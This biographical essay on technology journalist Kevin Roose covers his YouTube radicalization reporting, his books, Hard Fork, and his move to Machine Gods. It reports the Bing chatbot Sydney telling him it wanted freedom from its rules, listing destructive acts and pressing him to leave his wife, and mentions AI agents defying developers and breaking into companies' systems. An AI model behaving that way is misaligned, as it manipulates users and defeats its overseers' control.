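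In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record both what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube recommended to them, data the earlier study lacked. The recordings ran from July to December 2020. They defined a rabbit hole as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel or any other of its type. Only 3 percent of participants did this, and only 1 percent reached an extremist channel that way. Most views of extremist videos came from subscribers, and 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on them. The heaviest viewers tended to be people who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey.

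Under this strict definition, Cain's first Molyneux video would have counted, because Molyneux is on the researchers' list of extremist channels, but hardly anything would have counted after Cain subscribed. The dates matter more. YouTube had changed its algorithm in January 2019 to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so the low figures for 2020 don't show what it was doing in 2015. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the most susceptible viewers may have radicalized before the change. Roose also thought the change had worked. He told Zuckerman that extreme creators who used to get millions of views were now complaining that they couldn't get 100,000.

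Two later studies addressed the complaint about anonymous data. For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues asked 1,639 people to follow YouTube's recommendations in their own accounts in the fall of 2020. Some clicked whatever interested them, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the first suggestion. YouTube recommended videos similar to the one on screen, and the range narrowed as people went on, but the recommendations drifted toward moderately conservative videos whatever the viewer's politics. The other study, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used automated accounts. For accounts with very right-wing histories, the average slant of the recommended videos rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

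So YouTube probably wasn't converting large numbers of viewers to the far right, at least after 2019. Roose's larger claim, which he attributed to critics and independent researchers, was that YouTube had built "a dangerous on-ramp to extremism". That has not held up well as a description of what usually happens. His narrower claim about Cain has not been refuted, mostly because none of these studies could test it.

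### Davos and *Futureproof*

Roose saw the YouTube stories as AI stories. He told Zuckerman that social media companies "suffer from an overconfidence in automation", because they trusted software to choose what people saw and judged it by easy measures such as clicks and watch time. When Zuckerman brought up automatically generated text, Roose mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model (a system trained to predict text), but said that YouTube's recommendations were the real cutting edge of AI. That was a reasonable view in 2020, judged by profits, but three years later he would be writing about language models.

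He had already written about AI's effect on jobs. In January 2019 he reported from the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland, that many executives wanted machines to replace their workers. "They'll never admit it in public", he wrote, in a line quoted in Truthdig's *Executives at Davos Are Eager for Automation*. He had noticed a similar gap between what people said in public and in private at the Kappa Beta Phi dinner seven years earlier. In *The Hidden Automation Agenda of the Davos Elite*, Roose argued that even if automation eliminated some jobs, executives could still choose whether to share the gains with workers or keep them for themselves and their shareholders.

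His third book, *Futureproof* (2021), is about how people can prepare for automation. Roose argues that companies and governments are already automating work in dull ways that people barely notice, such as self-checkout lanes, and that people have prepared badly by trying to compete with machines. He said on Fresh Air's *The Age Of Automation Is Now* that they should learn "to be more like humans".

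The first and most important of the book's nine rules is to do work that is surprising, social or scarce. Work is surprising if it involves messy situations without fixed rules, social if it meets emotional needs, and scarce if it requires unusual combinations of skills or deals with emergencies. Most of the other rules follow from this one. "Resist machine drift" means not letting recommendation software make your choices for you, and "demote your devices" applies the same idea to phones. "Leave handprints" means letting people see the human effort in your work. "Don't be an endpoint" means avoiding jobs that consist of passing information from one machine to another. Roose tells managers to treat AI like an army of chimpanzees, useful but in need of constant supervision. In the remaining rules, he calls for stronger safety nets and local communities, for teaching skills such as reading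 a room, and for supporting people who are trying to make technology fairer.

The New York Times Book Review, part of Roose's own paper, called the book "concise, insightful and sophisticated". Krook, in *Robot rules*, called its sentence "There is no such thing as an inherently robot-proof job" a "stunning admission", and it does sit oddly with the book's title. Roose argues that safety depends more on how people do a job than on which job they have. This makes his advice hard to test, because anyone who loses a job to a machine may have been doing it too much like a machine.

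The first rule looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2021. AI agents now often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. None of this is routine work. The social part of the rule also looks weaker, and some of the evidence comes from Roose, who later spent a month with AI companions and found them "surprisingly good company". The advice about supervision has aged better, because developers still can't fully control what their systems do, and so has the sentence that stunned Krook.

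### The column for sale, and the column on AI's progress

In March 2021, the month *Futureproof* came out, Roose wrote a column about non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are certificates of ownership recorded on a blockchain, the kind of shared digital ledger that cryptocurrencies use. He turned the column into an NFT and put it up for auction to benefit the Neediest Cases Fund, a Times charity. It sold the next day for $560,000. "I'm just staring at my screen laughing uncontrollably", he wrote on Twitter.

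Roose had long reported by taking part in what he covered, as when he lived in a Liberty dormitory and when he invited hackers to attack him for Fusion. In the NFT sale, his participation affected the result more than usual, because the buyer got a piece of a famous newspaper's history and a lot of publicity. The price was therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary NFT was worth, though it did show how much money people were looking to spend. The proceeds went to charity, so Roose didn't profit from a craze he was covering.

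Roose was soon taking AI more seriously than he had in the interview with Zuckerman. In his August 2022 column "We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting", he described experimenting with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes images from written descriptions. He argued that AI was improving much faster than most politicians and members of the public realized. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later.

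## Hard Fork, the turn to AI and the departure from the Times, 2022 to 2026

In 2021, during the cryptocurrency boom, Roose and Casey Newton pitched The New York Times a podcast called "Not Gonna Make It". Newton, a former reporter at the technology site The Verge, ran his own newsletter, Platformer. The title was a taunt that crypto investors used on people who stayed out of the market. The show would have had three hosts chatting about crypto, meme stocks and the metaverse. The Times turned it down, which Roose now thinks was wise.

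Shortly afterwards Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, left her Times podcast, and the paper gave the podcast's feed and its subscribers to Roose and Newton. Someone else was already using the title they wanted, so they settled for Hard Fork, a crypto term for a rule change that splits a blockchain in two. The show launched in October 2022, and Roose recalls that most of the first reviewers asked who had put "these idiots" in Swisher's feed.

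### From crypto to AI

Within weeks Elon Musk bought Twitter, where Newton had good sources, and the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Then, on November 30, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newton writes in *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026) that he and Roose started taking large language models extremely seriously after a short time with ChatGPT. The audience grew as they talked about AI more. Newton also admits he still fears that if the show had started a little earlier, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would have come on and "beguiled us".

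The hosts wrote these accounts in 2026, when they were leaving to start a company devoted to AI, and the accounts make the turn sound more accidental than it was. A launch notice in Podcast Business Journal (2022) already listed stories "From the Metaverse to Generative A.I.", and Roose had written his column on how good AI was getting in August 2022. He had already picked the subject when ChatGPT gave him a much bigger audience for it.

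The hosts also differ on how completely the show turned to AI. Roose says they decided to focus "pretty much exclusively on AI", while Newton says they made room for other stories. The 2026 episode notes for The New York Times' *Hard Fork* fit Newton's version a little better. They include prediction markets, Tim Cook's legacy at Apple and jury verdicts against social media companies, though nearly every episode also had something about AI.

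### The Sydney conversation

Roose's best-known article came four months into the show's run. Microsoft had just added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its Bing search engine, and Roose had liked it enough to write that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite. On the evening of February 14, 2023, he talked to the chatbot for two hours. Two days later the Times published his account and the full transcript.

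Roose began by asking the chatbot about its rules and then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot replied that if it had one, it would be tired of its rules and want to be free and alive. When he asked what its shadow self might do, it listed destructive acts, and Microsoft's safety filter deleted some of its answers as he watched. Later it told him that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married. "You're married, but you don't love your spouse", it answered. He tried to change the subject, at one point asking for help buying a rake, but it kept returning to its love for him.

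Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the exchange was part of the learning process. On February 17 the company limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty per day, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model. It began loosening the limits within days.

After the conversation, Roose wrote that he knew the program only predicted text and was not sentient, but that he now worried less about chatbots getting facts wrong than about their talking people into doing harm. Others thought he had been credulous. A language model continues whatever text it is given, and it has learned from plenty of stories about chatbots with a dark side, so someone who asks a chatbot about its dark side will get a similar story. Newton remembers "a fair amount of ridicule", which he puts down to commentators' refusal to admit that anything important was happening.

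The skeptical explanation accounts well for the chatbot's talk of a shadow self, because Roose had supplied the idea. It accounts less well for the declarations of love, which continued while he was trying to talk about gardening tools. The transcript is good evidence that Microsoft had released a product whose behavior it could not predict, though it is no evidence that the chatbot wanted anything. The new limits suggest that Microsoft also considered the chatbot unpredictable.

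On his website, Roose says the conversation "sparked a global debate about AI safety", which overstates its role. Other users had been posting hostile exchanges with Bing all week, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson had published his long encounter with Sydney the day before. Roose's version reached far more people, partly because the story of a chatbot trying to break up a marriage is easy to retell. Later chatbots absorbed some of these accounts, and in 2024 Roose found that several described him unfavorably, apparently as a result. He wrote a column about trying to manipulate them into liking him, which partly worked.

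### Inside the AI companies

Roose's next big AI stories after Sydney were about the people who build such systems. In the summer of 2023 he spent several weeks reporting at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He found employees building a powerful AI system while worrying that such systems might be catastrophic, and some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb.

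In June 2024 Roose reported the warnings of nine current and former OpenAI employees, who said the company was racing recklessly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had used strict agreements to keep departing staff from criticizing it. The best known of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up the right to keep his shares, worth about $1.7 million, rather than sign such an agreement. That made him a more credible source than most insiders, who usually stand to gain or lose money from what they say about AI.

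The podcast gave Roose regular access to the heads of AI companies. By June 2026 he and Newton had interviewed OpenAI's Sam Altman twice, Anthropic's Dario Amodei twice and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis three times. Roose writes that Silicon Valley chief executives were also among the listeners who wrote in.

Both hosts had interests to disclose. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of infringing its copyright by training AI on its articles, which both companies deny. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as Newton states at the top of his columns. If these interests had any effect on the hosts' coverage, they would bias it against OpenAI and toward Anthropic, its closest rival. The lawsuit stopped involving Roose's employer when he left the Times. The Anthropic connection now matters more to him, because Newton owns half of their company. Anthropic went public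 in the fall of 2026, so if Newton's fiancé holds shares, as employees of such companies usually do, their value changes daily with the news the show covers.

### Taking powerful AI seriously

Roose set out his views most fully in a March 2025 column, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." He expected one or more companies to claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly sooner. He thought people should argue less about whether a given system counted as AGI and more about what to do, because governments and most institutions had no plan. He also wrote that hardened skeptics were wrong on the merits and giving people a false sense of security.

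He gave three reasons. The people closest to the technology were alarmed by how fast it was improving. The models kept getting better at tasks that could be measured, and he had noticed the improvement in his own work. And it was safer to prepare too much than too little, because most of the preparations he had in mind, such as stronger cybersecurity and teaching students about AI, would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

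The first reason is the weakest, because people who sell AI benefit from claims that it is powerful. Roose knew this, and pointed out that researchers with no product to sell, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were saying similar things. The second has held up well, since AI systems improved faster over the next year and a half than most of the skeptics he was arguing with expected. The third is a sound argument for precautions that sacrifice little, but it doesn't help anyone decide about those that sacrifice a lot, such as slowing development, because that decision depends heavily on how likely AGI is.

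### The critics

The harshest attack on Roose's AI coverage came three months later, after he wrote on the social network Bluesky that "You can't be a serious critic" of AI while denying how useful it is. In Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* (2025), Albert Burneko granted that this was literally true but argued that hardly anyone claims AI has no uses. He said Roose was treating critics as if they made that claim in order to put much larger ones beyond dispute, for example that the technology is really intelligent, that it is the future and that the smart move is to adopt it.

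Burneko then asked why a reporter who had promoted cryptocurrency, and had told Times readers that a search engine wanted to steal him from his wife, wasn't too embarrassed to continue. He considered obvious motives such as attention and access to executives, but didn't believe anyone would give up their dignity for them. His theory was that some people sincerely think everyone's opinions are bets on who will win. To them, a critic of crypto is only predicting that it will fail, and is wrong if it succeeds. On this view Roose is betting on "the very rich and very powerful men and institutions backing them" rather than on crypto or AI themselves, and expects their victory to redeem everything he wrote along the way.

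The charge about crypto had been made before, and in much more detail. In March 2022 the Times published Roose's "The Latecomer's Guide to Crypto", an explainer that filled a section of the Sunday paper. He presented it as a sober, dispassionate account for people who were tired of nodding along without understanding crypto. Molly White, a software engineer who catalogs crypto frauds and failures, and about fifteen other critics responded by annotating his text passage by passage. They argued that he had repeated the industry's claims without testing them, had apparently not consulted any skeptics, and had produced something closer to an advertisement than an explanation. FTX collapsed eight months after the guide was published. White's case is the stronger of the two because readers can check it line by line, and Newton came close to conceding it with his remark about being beguiled.

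Burneko's theory is harder to defend. It is about Roose's private thinking, and almost anything favorable he wrote about a successful industry would seem to confirm it. His record also contains too many counterexamples. He mocked Wall Street's leaders, fought with Facebook over its data and blamed YouTube for radicalizing people, when all of them were succeeding. He also took up the complaints of former OpenAI employees.

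Burneko also thought that AI might become a "ruinous money-pit", like the crazes before it. It may yet ruin some investors, but the comparison with NFTs now looks weak. By the fall of 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and AI was an issue in the midterm elections. Roose was right about this, unlike most of his critics. That doesn't excuse the crypto guide, and Burneko could fairly reply that picking the winner is what he accused Roose of caring about.

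### Leaving the Times

On June 18, 2026, Talking Biz News reported in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026) that Roose would leave in August to start a media venture with Newton. In his farewell post, Roose had only praise for the paper. He wrote that he and Newton wanted to start a company and "build something we would own", and that Newton's success with Platformer had persuaded him that not all journalists were bad with money. He said that leaving a salaried job was a little terrifying, a feeling labeled a "leap-wobble" by Claude, which he had enlisted as his career adviser.

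Newton gave much the same reason, writing that San Francisco's founder culture was contagious. Neither host complained of interference or a dispute over AI. Money probably mattered too. A week after the announcement, *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (Roush, 2026) reported that both had signed with UTA. *The Times' Talent Trap* (Korach, 2026) counted them among several video and podcast stars who had left the paper for more lucrative work. Korach reported that the departures irritated the Times's leaders because those leaders had been talking openly about making the paper a video powerhouse.

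Roose had promised that the final episode of *Hard Fork* would come out in August, but it came out on September 18. The hosts did begin their goodbyes in August, retiring two regular segments, the Hot Mess Express on August 7 and HatGPT on August 28, according to The New York Times' episode notes. Newton published his farewell column on September 17, "on the eve of Hard Fork's final episode". According to the Times' episode listing, the final episode ended with an "Exit AMA", in which he and Roose answered listeners' questions about the show and what came next.

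The Times kept *Hard Fork*'s name and feed, much as it had kept Swisher's. On October 1 it introduced Max Read, who writes a technology newsletter, as guest host "for the next few months", with a changing panel of Times reporters. AI remained the main subject. An early episode was about Anthropic's private meetings with religious scholars, and in late October and November the new team covered the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Roose and Newton therefore had to compete with their old show for listeners who had subscribed to hear them.

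### Machine Gods and "AI realism"

Two days before the last episode of Hard Fork, the hosts announced its successor, Machine Gods. The new show would have two episodes a week, one for interviews and one for news and analysis, made for YouTube first and also distributed as a podcast. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show*, reported that Roose and Newton own their company, Machine Gods Media, in equal shares, while NPR handles distribution and sells the advertising. NPR approached them that summer, soon after hiring a new chief content officer, Nadine Zylstra, who wanted to bring in outside talent and was willing to let creators keep the rights to their work.

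NPR could offer a place on public radio from early 2027, which a YouTube channel couldn't. Newton told Flynn and Fischer that this would reach people involved in making policy in Washington at a critical time for AI regulation. That is a good reason to choose NPR, but it also makes it more important for Newton to disclose on the air his connection to Anthropic, which has a large stake in those regulations.

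Roose described the show's approach as "AI realism". According to a promotional email summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), this meant taking the technology seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed. In NPR's announcement (2026), Roose called AI "the biggest story of our lifetimes" and said most coverage was either cheerleading or doomsaying. He told Flynn and Fischer, "We are not doomers", and also rejected the label of accelerationist, meaning someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible.

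This describes the tone clearly enough, but it doesn't tell listeners much about what Roose believes. Anyone would call their own view realistic, and a person could accept the whole definition while putting the chance of catastrophe at one percent or forty. The 2025 column was more useful because it gave dates and could turn out to be wrong. Roose's website jokingly bills Machine Gods as "the official podcast of the Singularity", the hypothetical moment when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow, which would be an odd joke if he thought the whole idea was hype.

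### The AGI Chronicles

On September 29 The Atlantic named Roose a contributing writer. In a memo reprinted in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026), the editors praised his obsessive curiosity about technology and recalled the chatbot that had tried to break up his marriage. The same day the magazine ran an excerpt from his fourth book, on the feud between Altman and Amodei and why Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

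Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, based on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, came out on October 6, 2026. The publisher describes it as the story of AGI's birth, told by the people creating it or trying to stop it, and defines AGI as a machine at least as smart as humans "at everything our brains can do". This is a stricter definition than the one in Roose's 2025 column, which covered "almost all" tasks.

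Roose's book makes a historical argument. AI agents that defied their developers had alarmed the public over the previous few months, and CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* presented the book as an explanation of how this had happened. As NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) summarized it, the billionaires behind the technology had been fighting about the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more. The excerpt traces the rivalry between two of the largest AI companies to a falling-out among former colleagues.

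This is a plausible account of why the companies race each other even though their leaders say they fear the result, but it depends heavily on what those leaders and their colleagues chose to tell him. Everyone involved in the split at OpenAI has reason to remember it as a matter of principle, so 150 interviews help only where the witnesses disagree or have documents. Cheaper computing and investors' money were also pushing every company in the same direction, so a story centered on a few executives can overstate their influence.

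*The AGI Chronicles* became a New York Times bestseller and, according to Roose's website, received starred reviews from Publishers Weekly and Kirkus. The Kirkus review calls it a record of "the strangest decade in our history", in which computational statistics turned into AI "for better or for worse". On the publisher's page, Walter Isaacson, who wrote a biography of Musk, calls it "exciting and brilliantly reported". Such quotations are advertising, and NPR's interest in the book is not quite independent either, since NPR sells the ads on Roose's show.

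On November 20 Roose discussed the year in AI with David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. Topics included the campaign against data centers, fears of job losses and human extinction, Anthropic's sale of shares, and a spy scandal at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. What appears to be the written version is headlined *The Case for A.I. Optimism* and is billed as giving Roose's reasons "not to freak out, too much".
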